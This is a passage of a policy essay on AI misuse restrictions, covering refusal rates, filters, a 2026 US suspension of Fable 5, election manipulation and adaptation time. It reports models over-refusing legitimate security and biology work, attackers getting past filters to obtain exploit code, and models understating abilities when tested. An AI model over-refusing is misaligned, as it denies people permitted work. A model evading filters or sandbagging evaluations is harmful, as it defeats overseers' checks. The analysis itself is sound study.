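The OALABS researchers oppose broader refusals because they would harm legitimate testers, while attackers could move to older or less restrictive models. The claim about attackers is less certain than the claim about testers. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) reports that Cisco's Talos group studied AI logs that hackers had accidentally exposed and found that hackers of all skill levels relied mostly on closed models. They may have no reason to leave while the guardrails are so easy to get around. But if less restrictive models served them equally well, more of them would presumably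 have switched already, so stricter refusals would probably hinder them somewhat.

### What wrong refusals cost defenders and biologists

Honest users who say they are authorised can still be refused. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) examines 2,390 legitimate requests that student teams made while defending live computer systems against professional attackers in a US competition. Three models from 2024 refused 12.2% of the requests, counting evasive and watered-down answers as refusals. The rate was 34.3% for analysing malware and 43.8% for hardening systems (closing off ways in before an attacker finds them). The models refused no requests for help with reading logs, which rarely sound like hacking.

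Models refused students more often when they said they were on the defending team. The models refused 21.8% of requests that mentioned authorisation, compared with 11.6% of those that didn't. When Campbell and colleagues reworded the same tasks to remove the mention of authorisation, the refusal rate fell to 13.7%.

These are old models, and Opus 4.5 evidently reacted to such claims quite differently in the OALABS case. Both results arise because anyone can type that they have permission, so a model must either believe the claim and help criminals or distrust it and obstruct defenders. Honest and dishonest requests can be identical, so the developer needs some evidence from outside the conversation to tell them apart.

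Some AI models refuse biologists' requests far more often than others. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) gave 19 models the same 141 requests for help with protein design. The requests came in groups of three, with the same kind of task applied to targets of increasing risk. In one group, the task was to design a protein that binds to a human protein, then to one from the tuberculosis bacterium, then to a staphylococcal toxin. The models' rates of outright refusal ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%. Because the set includes risky targets, a refusal isn't necessarily an error, but the lowest and highest rates are unlikely to both be right.

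A model that refuses more isn't necessarily better at telling risky requests from harmless ones. Weidener and colleagues scored each model on how much more often it refused the riskiest targets than the harmless ones. Grok 4.20 ranked first on this score but seventh on total refusals. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 65% lower than earlier versions and was no better at detecting risky requests.

Even that score depends on a disputable view of what a model should refuse, since a protein that binds to a toxin might be a treatment for it. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026) treats refusal as a question with no single correct answer, and notes that a model that refuses the benchmark's routine tasks is stricter than the journals that published the methods.

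Wrong refusals are also more disruptive when software makes the requests. A scientist can rephrase a refused question, but Weidener and colleagues point out that a refusal stops an automated pipeline altogether. If a design run has 20 steps and each has an independent 1% chance of refusal, about 18% of runs will fail.

Some over-blocking is deliberate. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, its filters sent flagged requests in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to an older model, Opus 4.8. Fewer than 5% of sessions triggered a filter, but that average understates the effect on biologists, because the filters caught most requests in biology and chemistry. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company accepted this because the alternative was to hold the model back for weeks or months. Biologists lost much of what an unfiltered Fable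 5 would have offered, but they were no worse off than if it had not been released. A year earlier, according to Time's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, the company was trying to block only the most pernicious misuses.

The filters have since become narrower. In August, Anthropic reported that an update had cut the number of biology requests sent to a weaker model by about 85% in its own tests. Students, clinicians and people with everyday health questions should benefit most. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to a weaker model, and Anthropic says Fable 5 isn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

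Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* announced in September that the cybersecurity filters would intervene about 60% less often in an average coding session. Part of that reduction comes from a rule change that allows the new model to look for software vulnerabilities, though still not to write code that exploits them.

Legitimate users therefore faced the bluntest version of these restrictions for the first two or three months. If open-weight models take four to seven months to match Fable 5's cyber skills, as they did with earlier models, those first months are a large part of the time the restriction is useful.

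Limiting a model to approved organisations also shuts out other defenders. Mythos 5, which is Fable 5 without the cyber filters, initially went to a small group of security organisations and infrastructure providers. Its successor, Mythos 5.1, is available only to selected US organisations. A security team outside the US that wants help running test attacks on its own network has to use a weaker model.

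### The June 2026 directive

Fable 5's users lost access to it three days after its launch. On 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, inside or outside the country, including the company's own employees. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that an official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter ordering the suspension. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality immediately, so it disabled both models for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the order as the recall of a product deployed to hundreds of millions of people.

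Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives the company's account of the cause. Amazon researchers had found a way to get past Fable 5's filters and have it identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic then tried the same thing on less capable models. Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities, and every model Anthropic tested, including Haiku 4.5, could write the demonstration.

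If that is right, the suspension prevented almost no harm from the reported technique, because an attacker could use another model. The government may have had a larger risk in mind. Before launch, the UK's AI Security Institute had made some progress towards a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a whole class of harmful behaviour. Anthropic expects someone will eventually find one. But the letter didn't explain the security concern, so outsiders can't tell how much harm the government thought it was preventing.

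The government lifted the order on 30 June and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time, but it also flags harmless coding and debugging requests more often. Rentier Digital, a personal blog, reports a small test by a project called BridgeMind in which 9 of 12 debugging tasks went to Opus 4.8 instead. The overall debugging score fell from 86.2 to 25.9, but this exaggerates what users lost, because BridgeMind scored those nine tasks as zero and users would still have got Opus 4.8's answers.

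Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that Washington also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

### Monitoring users and withholding weights

A rule that depends on who is using a model requires someone to check who the users are. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig tells companies to evaluate whether they need internal controls to establish the nationality of AI users. Restrictions on misuse can also require storing users' data. Anthropic began keeping all traffic to its most capable models for 30 days to detect attacks spread over many requests. It acknowledges that this harms its relations with customers, some of whom may have promised their own clients confidentiality.

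Some of that burden is avoidable. Anthropic is introducing a system in which business customers keep the data in their own cloud storage and by default do any human review themselves. The developer then sees less, though colleagues may still read the conversations of the customer's employees.

As a capability gets cheaper, restrictions on it could eventually apply to individual citizens, which Bernardi and colleagues consider impractical and undesirable. Enforcing a ban on a particular use of an open-weight model would require knowing what people do on their own computers.

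Developers can avoid that problem by not releasing the weights, but the public loses the benefits of openness. Bernardi and colleagues list among these benefits more innovation, less concentrated markets, more widely distributed decision-making and better outside scrutiny. Researchers who have the weights can retrain a model, study its internal workings and repeat an experiment years later on the same system. With a closed model, they can do only what the developer allows, for as long as the developer keeps it running. Open models also give businesses a cheaper alternative, which limits what closed developers can charge.

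Privacy and local control matter most to users who can't send their data to another company. A clinic can run an open-weight model on its own machines without its patients' records leaving the building. Because nobody can recall an open-weight model, the clinic is guaranteed continued access, and no order to a developer could have switched its model off on 12 June. The inability to recall a model is a serious problem, however, when the model is dangerous.

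Many other users would lose little if all models were closed, since a closed model would do the same job at a price they can afford. Open models have also already been used to make intimate deepfakes of people who never consented and images of child sexual abuse, as Bernardi and colleagues mention. The relevant comparison is between the extra benefit and the extra harm from releasing the weights, and both are harder to measure than a refusal rate.

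### Narrower filters, filtered training data and vetting

Better filters can considerably reduce wrong refusals. *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026) compares a general safety filter with one built on a model already trained on biomedical text. The general filter wrongly blocked 11.3% of 300 harmless questions about proteins, and the specialised one blocked 1.0%. At those rates, the invented example above would have about 113,000 wrong refusals with the general filter and 10,000 with the specialised one. However, three errors in 300 are too few to tell a 1% error rate from a 2% one. The specialised filter's detection rate also fell to 92% when the testers disguised dangerous requests as legitimate research, much as the OALABS attacker did.

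*BioFirewall* (2026) describes a still narrower filter, which screens plans for editing genomes. It refused none of 288 legitimate plans, though the true rate of wrongful refusals could be as high as 1.03% on the usual statistical assumptions. The plans were variations on fixed templates, so the test is weak evidence of how the filter would handle scientists' own wording. The test also didn't measure how many dangerous plans the filter catches, and a filter that let everything through would have got the same result.

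*BioTIER* (2026), which tested 52 models on dangerous and benign questions, gives better evidence that a model can be both strict and useful. Models that refused more in high-risk areas didn't necessarily refuse more ordinary biology questions. Developers whose models refuse both could therefore probably allow more benign questions without allowing more dangerous ones, at least where people agree about what is dangerous.

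Filtering the training data avoids judging each request, but it withholds the knowledge from every user. Bernardi and colleagues warn that removing a model's knowledge of virology could hinder students and scientists trying to fight disease. Filtering works best for knowledge that very few legitimate users need, or where the developer can offer those users a separate, unfiltered model.

Keeping a skill out of training is less suitable for cyber skills, which overlap heavily with ordinary programming. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that Anthropic kept cybersecurity tasks out of the training of Claude Opus 5. Opus 5's filters intervene less often than Fable 5's, but Anthropic still found them necessary.

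Trusted access means giving vetted users capabilities that the developer withholds from the public. Vetting provides independent evidence that a user has permission, which a typed claim does not. Wrong refusals mainly affect a few professions, so vetting their members could prevent many of these refusals while the public filter stays strict. Anthropic has one programme for security work and another for the life sciences, which had enrolled its first participants by September.

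Vetting is easiest for people who work at established institutions. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* admits selected institutions that have service agreements with the company, after a review of their governance and safety arrangements. OpenAI acknowledges that its standard safeguards can cause considerable friction for some researchers with beneficial aims. A student, a small laboratory or a freelance security researcher may be unable to produce the paperwork that a pharmaceutical company can, however good their reasons. Nationality rules exclude more people, including volunteers abroad who maintain software that American companies use. Anthropic says it is working with the US government to give more domestic and international partners access to Mythos 5.1.

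Vetted accounts are also worth stealing. The OALABS attacker was using another person's Claude installation and had several more in his files. Someone who breaks into a vetted user's computer could get the less restricted model in the same way, so a developer that admits more small laboratories and freelancers has to worry about how well each one protects its computers.

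## Finding and comparing adaptive measures, with election manipulation as the example

Adaptive measures cost money, and some burden legitimate users as restrictions do, so somebody has to choose among them. One way is to pick a single threat model, list the measures that could act at each later step of the chain, and estimate the effect and cost of each.

Bernardi and colleagues suggest starting from one link in the chain and working outwards. If the harm is a break-in at a company's network, an analyst can list the uses of AI that might lead to it, such as phishing or help for a dishonest employee. The analyst can then list the damage that might follow, such as stolen data or an attack on physical machinery. Sometimes the best measure hasn't been invented yet, as was once true of airbags. For the estimates, they suggest modelling, controlled trials and natural experiments, in which researchers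 compare places that happen to have different rules.

### A four-year example

The formula used earlier for phishing, N × p × L (attempts × chance of success × average loss), gives the expected yearly harm from most kinds of misuse. Restrictions leave fewer people with the means to try, so they lower N, as avoidance does.

In an invented example, a threat involves 200 attempts a year, of which 5% succeed, and each success causes a loss of $10 million. Without any intervention, ten attempts succeed each year and cost $100 million, or $400 million over four years. A restriction cuts attempts by 80% in the first year and 40% in the second, then stops working because anyone can download a comparable model. A defence halves the success rate from the second year, and a remedy cuts the loss per success by 30% from the third year.

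| Expected harm, $ million | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No measures | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 400 |
| Restriction only | 20 | 60 | 100 | 100 | 280 |
| Adaptation only | 100 | 50 | 35 | 35 | 220 |
| Both | 20 | 30 | 35 | 35 | 120 |

The restriction alone saves $120 million and adaptation alone saves $180 million, but together they save $280 million, which is $20 million less than the sum. The difference comes from year 2, the only year in which both work. The restriction prevents 80 attempts that year, four of which would have succeeded, and the defence would have stopped two of those four anyway. Only the restriction works in the first year, before the defence is ready, and only adaptation works in the last two, after the restriction has failed.

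The overlap affects how long a restriction is worth keeping. In year 2 the restriction saves $40 million if nobody has adapted, but only $20 million if the defence is working. If the restriction costs legitimate users $30 million that year, it is worth keeping only if nobody has adapted, so a regulator who ignores the defence will keep it too long.

The calculation treats the three factors as independent, but a restriction may stop the least skilled attackers first, leaving those more likely to succeed. If the 40 attempts left in year 1 succeed 10% of the time instead of 5%, the year's harm is $40 million, twice the figure in the table. Defences can also divert attackers to less protected victims, in which case the country gains less than the defended company.

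An average loss can also hide rare disasters. An average of $10 million could mean that every successful attempt costs about that much, or that one in a thousand costs $10 billion and the rest almost nothing. In the second case, four years without a disaster would be very little evidence that the measures work.

### Prevention and damage limitation in economics

Economists have studied this kind of choice since 1972, when Isaac Ehrlich and Gary Becker distinguished self-protection, which lowers the chance of a loss, from self-insurance, which lowers its size. A burglar alarm is self-protection, and a fire extinguisher is self-insurance. Avoidance and defence are forms of self-protection, and remedy is a form of self-insurance. *National self-insurance and self-protection against adversity* extends the distinction from individuals to countries, including cases where nobody sells insurance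 against the loss.

Preventing harm and limiting its damage partly substitute for each other, since an alarm is worth less to a household with little to lose. Limiting the damage can also weaken the motive to prevent it, which economists call moral hazard. A fund that repaid every phishing victim in full might make customers less careful with their passwords, so the probability of harm (p) would rise as the loss (L) fell.

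Kane and Shogren (2000) applied the same theory to climate policy in *Linking Adaptation and Mitigation in Climate Change Policy*. They argue that understanding how mitigation (cutting emissions) and adaptation affect each other could help reduce risk more for less money. *Adaptation and Mitigation Costs and the Linkages between Them*, from the IPCC, the UN's climate science panel, adds that if governments plan emission cuts without counting how people will adapt on their own, policy is likely to cost more than it needs to without reducing risk further. The regulator in the example above makes the same mistake.

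De Bruin, Dellink and Tol (2007), in *AD-DICE*, put numbers on the trade-off by adding adaptation to DICE, a widely used model of the climate and the world economy. In their version, adaptation removes a fraction P of the damage that warming would otherwise do, and its cost as a share of output is

γ₁P^γ₂, with γ₂ greater than 1.

People use the cheapest options first, so each further cut in damage costs more than the last. Adapting further is worthwhile until the next step costs as much as the damage it prevents. They found that the best level of adaptation removes 33% of the damage on average, and that the first 15% is extremely cheap to remove. Adaptation alone did better than mitigation alone, and using both did best.

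With AI as well, restrictions and defences tend to become more burdensome the further they are taken, which is a reason to combine them. The first steps of either may impose little burden. For example, a restriction might begin by refusing only the few requests that almost no honest user makes. The last steps are likely to impose much more, so a mix will often be less burdensome than pushing one approach to its limit.

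The timing in AD-DICE doesn't carry over to AI. In that model, adaptation removes most of the cost of climate change in earlier periods and mitigation does so later, the reverse of the four-year example. Emission cuts take decades to affect temperatures but have a lasting effect, whereas a restriction on an AI capability works immediately and then becomes less effective. De Bruin and colleagues also assume that each decade's adaptation takes effect within that decade, which is reasonable for a century of warming but not for a capability that may reach open-weight models within months. The order of adaptation and mitigation also varies among climate models.

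### Listing the measures against election manipulation

In Bernardi and colleagues' threat model for elections, someone uses generative AI to impersonate a politician or to tailor disinformation to individual voters. The initial harm is that voters come to hold false beliefs about the election. They might take a faked speech for a real one, or get the voting day wrong. The impact is a result that differs from what voters want, or a loss of trust that leads to political instability.

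They also count it as harm when AI manipulates people into weighing the candidates differently than their "authentic selves" would. This is much harder to identify than a false belief, because campaigns exist to change how people weigh the candidates. An analyst has to decide early which of the two harms to fix. Officials can correct a wrong polling date, whoever posts it, but a persuasive and accurate case for a candidate contains nothing to correct, even if a machine wrote it.

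The measures they list act on different factors and need different estimates.

| Measure | Factor it lowers | What an analyst would need to estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal penalties for interference | Attempts | How many culprits the courts can reach |
| "Proof of humanity" for new accounts | Attempts | How many bots get through and how many people it keeps out |
| Provenance records | Success rate | How much genuine footage carries them |
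| Detection tools, followed by removal, labels or users' notes | Success rate | Errors in both directions, and how long a correction takes |
| Awareness campaigns | Success rate | How many fakes people reject, and how many genuine clips |
| Impartial investigations | Loss | Whether the losing side accepts the findings |
| Rerunning the vote | Loss | The cost, and whether the second result is sounder |

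Proof of humanity is evidence that a person, not a program, is opening an account. Provenance records, attached to a photo or video when someone takes or edits it, let others check where it came from.

The last measure, rerunning the election, is the most drastic. Bernardi and colleagues cite reruns in Germany, India, Malawi and Serbia, but would reserve them for extreme cases with robust evidence. That evidence is easier to get when officials have miscounted or altered ballots, because investigators can examine the ballots. Nobody can say how many votes a fake video changed. A rerun also gives the manipulator another chance, and the possibility of a rerun gives every losing party a reason to allege manipulation.

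### AI in American elections since 2024

Many people expected the 2024 US presidential election to be the "first AI election", according to The Fulcrum's *AI Disinformation Could Be One of the Biggest Threats* (2026). In paid advertising, that description fits the November 2026 midterms much better. Spending on AI-generated political ads rose from about $50,000 in 2024 to over $187 million on close to 300 ads in 2026, according to CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway*. The figures come from the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising and warns in *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) that it undercounts AI-generated ads. It finds them through news reports, disclaimers and its own viewing, so it will miss AI that nobody discloses or notices.

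KPBS's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (2026) reports that more than 90% of the money spent on the ads supported Republican candidates, many of whom lost. Strategists from both parties said afterwards that the ads had been neither pivotal nor memorable. In March, however, strategists and experts had thought such ads appeared effective, according to The Straits Times' *AI deepfakes blur reality in 2026 US midterm campaigns* (2026).

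The election results don't show whether the ads won votes. The Democrats won by a landslide that many polls had predicted, so the ads may have gained the Republicans a point or two in races they were going to lose anyway. At most, the results show that the ads didn't overcome the national mood. Many of the ads were also deliberately absurd, such as one with four left-wing politicians plotting inside a Trojan horse, so they are weak evidence about realistic fakes. One Republican strategist expects realistic fakes to be indistinguishable from ordinary ads by 2028.

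Covert foreign campaigns had trouble finding an audience. CNA reports that Doppelgänger, a Russian operation, targeted the American, Israeli and French elections at once with more than 50 fake accounts and over 150,000 posts on X, amplified by over 1,000 bots. Three groups of China-linked accounts got most of their attention from within their own circles.

In a case like this, it helps to split p into the chance that a message reaches a voter and the chance that it convinces a voter it has reached. AI makes messages cheap to produce, which raises N, but it doesn't give people more time to read them. Higher volume does help operators get past moderation. Frances Haugen, a former Facebook engineer, points out in The Standard's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of US midterm elections* (2026) that an operator can keep tweaking a post until some versions get through.

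Operators can also reach the existing audiences of news outlets. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) describes how Iranian operatives used ChatGPT to invent seven reporters and tried to place almost 100 fabricated stories in small and medium-sized outlets. Legitimate outlets published some of them before OpenAI detected and stopped the operation. Checks on new social media accounts would have done little about the stories themselves, but editors might have caught them by telephoning the reporters.

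Saifuddin Ahmed, a communication researcher in Singapore, told CNA that it was too early to say whether election safeguards had worked. A quiet election could mean that few people attempted serious interference, that the defences worked, or that nobody has noticed the interference yet. Researchers depend on social media companies for the data needed to distinguish these explanations. The defences had also changed. Several AI companies and Meta set up election units, but the US government scaled back its election protection teams in 2025, and social media companies, including Meta, cut their safety teams.

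Voters can also form false beliefs when nobody is trying to mislead them. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) reports an audit in which Kevin Greene of Princeton asked AI systems when, where and how to vote and who was eligible. Accuracy was mostly about 92 to 95%, and was lower in Spanish than in English or Chinese. A Pew survey found that 8% of American adults had used a chatbot for information about the 2026 election. If each of them had asked one question like Greene's, roughly 0.4 to 0.6% of adults would have got a wrong answer.

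That may be too low, because people also see AI answers without opening a chatbot. The Standard reported another survey in which about two in five voters had received election details through an AI search summary. Making these answers more accurate would be a comparatively uncontroversial defence, since hardly anyone benefits when voters are given the wrong polling date. But Bode and Groome describe a large communication gap between AI companies and election officials, and many officials lack the skills or time to use these tools.

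### How persuasive AI is in conversation

Most of the 2026 ads were short videos that viewers watched passively, whereas a chatbot can answer a voter's particular objections. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, first published June 2026) tested how well this works in four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. The researchers were mainly from Oxford and the UK's AI Security Institute.

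In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with one of ten British policy proposals on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers then randomly assigned them to a text conversation with an AI system, a human persuader or, as a control, an AI system that discussed a non-political topic. They didn't tell participants whether their partner was human. After a median of 14 minutes, participants rated the proposal again. The effect is measured as the difference from the control group, in points on the scale.

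| Human persuaders | Their effect | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly recruited laypeople | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Top tenth of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |

The debaters had chosen the issues, had about eight hours of paid research time and could win up to £1,000. Forty-three of them returned for two four-hour coaching sessions, where they practised against the AI and saw what it would have written at any point in their own earlier conversations. The coaching reduced the AI's lead from 6.0 to 4.1 points. The 6.0 differs from the figure in the table because the researchers estimated AI's effect separately for each experiment.

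The AI's lead over the coached debaters disappeared when the researchers made its messages about as short and slow as theirs. It normally wrote 294 words per message, almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. The restricted AI also made about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation instead of 37. Across all the groups, the number of claims strongly predicted how far opinions moved. Because length, speed and number of claims changed together, the experiment can't fully separate their effects.

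More worryingly, accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. Participants whose partners made more inaccurate claims were hardly more likely to feel that someone had lied to them.

A fourth experiment measured behaviour. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking either to an AI or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity. Compared with the control conversation, the AI increased the average donation by 21 pence, and the canvassers increased it by just under 7 pence.

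Most of the effect on opinions faded. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations. Among those who answered, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. They found no lasting difference in willingness to donate. The follow-up doesn't show how fast the effect fades in the first days or weeks, which matters most for a campaign just before polling day.

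Reach also limits this kind of persuasion. The participants were paid, and few voters would spend 14 minutes arguing with a stranger about policy. Suppose a campaign gets 3% of voters into such a conversation and one in twenty of them switches from the other candidate to the campaign's own. That moves 0.15% of the votes and changes the margin by 0.3 percentage points, which matters only in a very close race. People who already talk to a chatbot every day are easier to reach, and its developer would be better placed to influence them than any outside campaign.

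The experiments suggest a defence that isn't on Bernardi and colleagues' list. A messaging service could limit the length and frequency of messages from unknown senders. But an AI held to human speed would still argue about as well as the coached debaters, and could do so with thousands of people at once. The service would therefore also have to limit the number of conversations each sender can have.

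### Evidence on labels, detection and awareness

Labels seem to do little against persuasive text. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier research in which labelling a message as AI-generated didn't make it less persuasive. This is unsurprising, since an argument can be sound even if a machine wrote it. The finding may not apply to deepfakes (realistic synthetic recordings of people doing or saying things they never did), because viewers learn from the label on a fake video that the event it shows didn't happen.

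A label also helps only if the ad carries it and viewers notice it. Salon's *We’ve tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads* (2026) reports that many of the ads carried no disclosure, because the rules differ between states. KPBS counted about 30 states with laws on deepfakes in campaign ads, and not all of those laws required a disclaimer. The Straits Times describes a deepfake of James Talarico, a Democratic Senate candidate, that had "AI generated" in small, easily missed type in a corner. Stricter rules could require larger type, but they mainly affect advertisers who identify themselves, and a covert foreign operation won't label its own fakes.

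Provenance records avoid that problem by marking what is genuine. A news agency can show that its footage came from a particular camera, and a forger can't easily do the same. But most genuine footage would have to carry such records before viewers could infer much from a missing one. Until then, a bystander's real video of a candidate taking a bribe would look as suspicious as a forgery.

Voters can't rely on general-purpose chatbots to spot fakes. The Brennan Center, an American law and policy institute, tested popular chatbots between February and August 2026. Ahmed, who worked on the study, reports that most could not identify AI-generated images, audio or video, even when they had generated the material themselves. Specialised detection software may do better. The chatbots did consistently push back against election conspiracy theories, so for now they are more useful to voters for checking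 claims than for checking whether a picture is real.

One example of an awareness measure is the information literacy toolkit created by Pennsylvania Governor Josh Shapiro's administration. Shapiro has promoted the toolkit and says students need to be able to verify what they see on social media, according to WPSU's *Voters to face unprecedented levels of AI-generated misinformation in 2026* (2025). The persuasion experiments suggest this will be hard, because people barely noticed inaccurate claims in conversations they had just had. General advice to be sceptical wouldn't tell them which claims to doubt.

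Scepticism can also make people's beliefs less accurate overall. Suppose a voter sees 100 political clips, two of them fake, and believes them all, so she is wrong about two. After a course on deepfakes, she spots one of the fakes but also rejects 5% of the 98 genuine clips. She is now wrong about one fake and about five genuine clips, three times as many errors as before. The course would still be worthwhile if the fakes were much more harmful than the genuine clips were useful, but somebody should check whether that is true.

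### What adaptation costs

General distrust is the least visible harm from adapting to election manipulation. Politicians gain from this distrust, an effect researchers call the liar's dividend. Once people believe that anything can be fake, a politician can dismiss a real recording as a forgery. About 61% of Americans were concerned that misleading deepfakes had affected the midterms, according to a survey that KPBS cites, though there is little sign so far that they did. Saifuddin Ahmed thinks the slow loss of trust in institutions is a bigger threat than changed votes. Fakes cause some of that distrust, but warnings about fakes can too, so an analyst should count distrust among the possible harms of an awareness campaign.

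Identity checks have different drawbacks. A social media company that asks new users for a passport will keep out many cheap bots, but also people without documents and people with good reasons to stay anonymous, such as whistleblowers. It will also hold identity records that could attract thieves. Methods that prove someone is a person without revealing who they are would reduce the privacy problem. A well-funded state operation could still pay real people to open accounts, so the checks would work better against large networks of bots than against a few dozen carefully run accounts.

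Limits on speech are hardest to design when a fake contains some truth. The Talarico ad showed a computer-altered version of the candidate reciting posts he had written years before. His opponents said voters were hearing his own words, but he had never filmed the video, and the remarks between the posts were invented. A ban on false footage would cover the ad, but it might also cover satire that nobody takes for real. If the law banned false statements instead, it would be unclear whether an accurate quotation in a fabricated scene counts as false. Salon reports that 78% of registered voters favour banning AI content that makes deceptive claims about candidates, but a court would still have to decide how to treat an ad like this one.

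A law against knowingly spreading false voting dates or places would be much narrower. It would not restrict political argument or satire, and courts could check the claims against official records. But it would address only a small part of the threat model, and it would also need fast corrections, because a prosecution after election day doesn't help someone who missed the vote.

Researchers could get better evidence on several of these measures. They could compare states that have deepfake laws with those that don't, though parties also spend more where races are close, which would make the comparison less reliable. An awareness course is easier to test. A state could give it to randomly chosen schools first, then ask pupils at all schools to judge a mixture of real and fake clips. The test needs real clips because a pupil who had learned to believe nothing would get full marks if all the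 clips were fake.

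## Making use of the time that a restriction buys

A restriction that will fail within months can still prevent a lot of harm if people spend those months preparing. In April 2025, Toner called this time the "adaptation buffer". It begins when there is clear warning that an AI capability will soon help people do something dangerous, and it ends when the capability is widely available. Much of the preparation she suggests needs no AI, such as teaching infrastructure operators which attacks to expect, planning how the economy would recover from a major cyberattack, and stockpiling protective equipment for an outbreak. She offers these examples only as a sketch, since she is not an expert in cybersecurity or biosecurity.

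### Comparing the buffer with a measure's lead time

Let W be the date of clear warning and A the date of wide availability. The buffer is

B = A − W.

A measure's lead time, T, runs from the decision to go ahead until the measure works. Reaching that decision also takes time, D. The measure is ready before the capability spreads only if

D + T < B.

If the first clear warning is the release of a closed model, the buffer lasts as long as open-weight models take to catch up, which AISI put at four to seven months for cyber skills. The table uses invented lead times for three things a water utility might do, and assumes a five-month buffer and no delay in deciding.

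| Measure | Lead time | Status when the buffer ends |
|---|---|---|
| Installing a software update | 10 days | In place for over four and a half months |
| Training staff to handle an attack | 4 months | In place for one month |
| Replacing the controllers that run the pumps | 3 years | 31 months from completion |

If the utility's board takes six weeks to approve the training, the training will finish two weeks late. Lead times also vary between organisations. A large bank has staff on call to install an update, but a village clinic may have to wait for a contractor's next visit.

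A measure that fails the test can still be worth starting, because the capability will remain available for years. The new controllers would protect the utility from the third year onwards. Until then, it needs a quicker measure such as segmentation, which divides a network so that staff can isolate an infected part while the rest keeps running. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists segmentation and offline backups among the measures against AI-enabled cyberattacks. The utility could order the controllers as soon as it receives the warning and start dividing its network the same week.

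Both dates are uncertain. Attackers needn't wait for an open-weight model if they can use prompts to get around a closed model's safeguards, as the OALABS attacker did, and a theft could end the buffer suddenly. Toner adds that someone might discover a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking. In that case A could come before W, leaving no buffer. She is pessimistic about a world where several new threats arrive within a few years, on top of economic or geopolitical turmoil.

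### Getting the warning earlier

An earlier warning lengthens the buffer without withholding anything from legitimate users. Toner welcomes uplift trials, in which developers measure how much a model helps people with the work of making a biological weapon. In April 2025, she judged that the buffer had already begun for the ability to help novices make known pathogens, because OpenAI had described its models as "on the cusp" of giving meaningful help.

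Bernardi and colleagues order the sources of warning by when they become available. Reports of large training runs come first and can hint at where new abilities will appear before the model exists. Tests for dangerous abilities come next, followed by data on how customers use the released model and then reports of harm. The earliest signals leave the most time to act but are the least certain.

The US government has acted on such a forecast at least once. By May 2024, almost two years before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the research agencies DARPA and ARPA-H were investing in protection for infrastructure because they expected AI that finds software flaws to spread. *To defend against malicious AI* (Nouri, 2025) reports that DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge showed that AI systems could find and patch flaws automatically. A government that had waited for Mythos Preview would have had only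 a few months to build such defenses from nothing.

Acting on forecasts means sometimes preparing for something that doesn't happen. Suppose preparation costs $10 million and will save $50 million if the capability arrives on schedule. Preparing is then worthwhile once the chance of an on-schedule arrival exceeds 20%, and an official who waits for proof loses months unnecessarily. The threshold is lower for measures such as backups, which also help against ordinary criminals.

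Tests can also give the warning too late. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) is a research agenda with contributions from more than 100 people from 13 countries. One of its priorities is to develop tests that still work when a model can detect that it is being tested and may understate its harmful abilities. A model that successfully understated them would delay the warning, while its rivals kept catching up at the same speed.

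### Releasing a model in stages

Staged release means making a model available in steps, to more people or with fewer limits each time. In the best-known early case, OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 but published only a small version, saying that people might use the full model to produce misleading news or spam. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, and outside researchers could study the smaller versions in the meantime. But in August, two graduate students published their own replication of the full model, which shows how easily other people can cut one developer's schedule short. OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse by November, so it is hard to tell from this case whether the delay prevented harm.

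OpenAI could not reverse any of those steps, because it was publishing weights. The developer of a closed model can set different limits for different users, and can tighten them again if something goes wrong. In May 2026, CyberScoop described three levels of access to GPT-5.5. The standard model was for general work, and a second version, with Trusted Access for Cyber, was for security professionals doing defensive jobs such as analysing malware. GPT-5.5-Cyber, the most capable version, was in preview for specialised work under controlled conditions.

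Bernardi and colleagues recommend staged release because it gives society more time to adapt and lets developers monitor how people use a model before everyone has it. The monitoring protects people only if the developer is willing to postpone the next stage because of what it learns. If the stages follow fixed dates regardless, society still gets some extra time to adapt.

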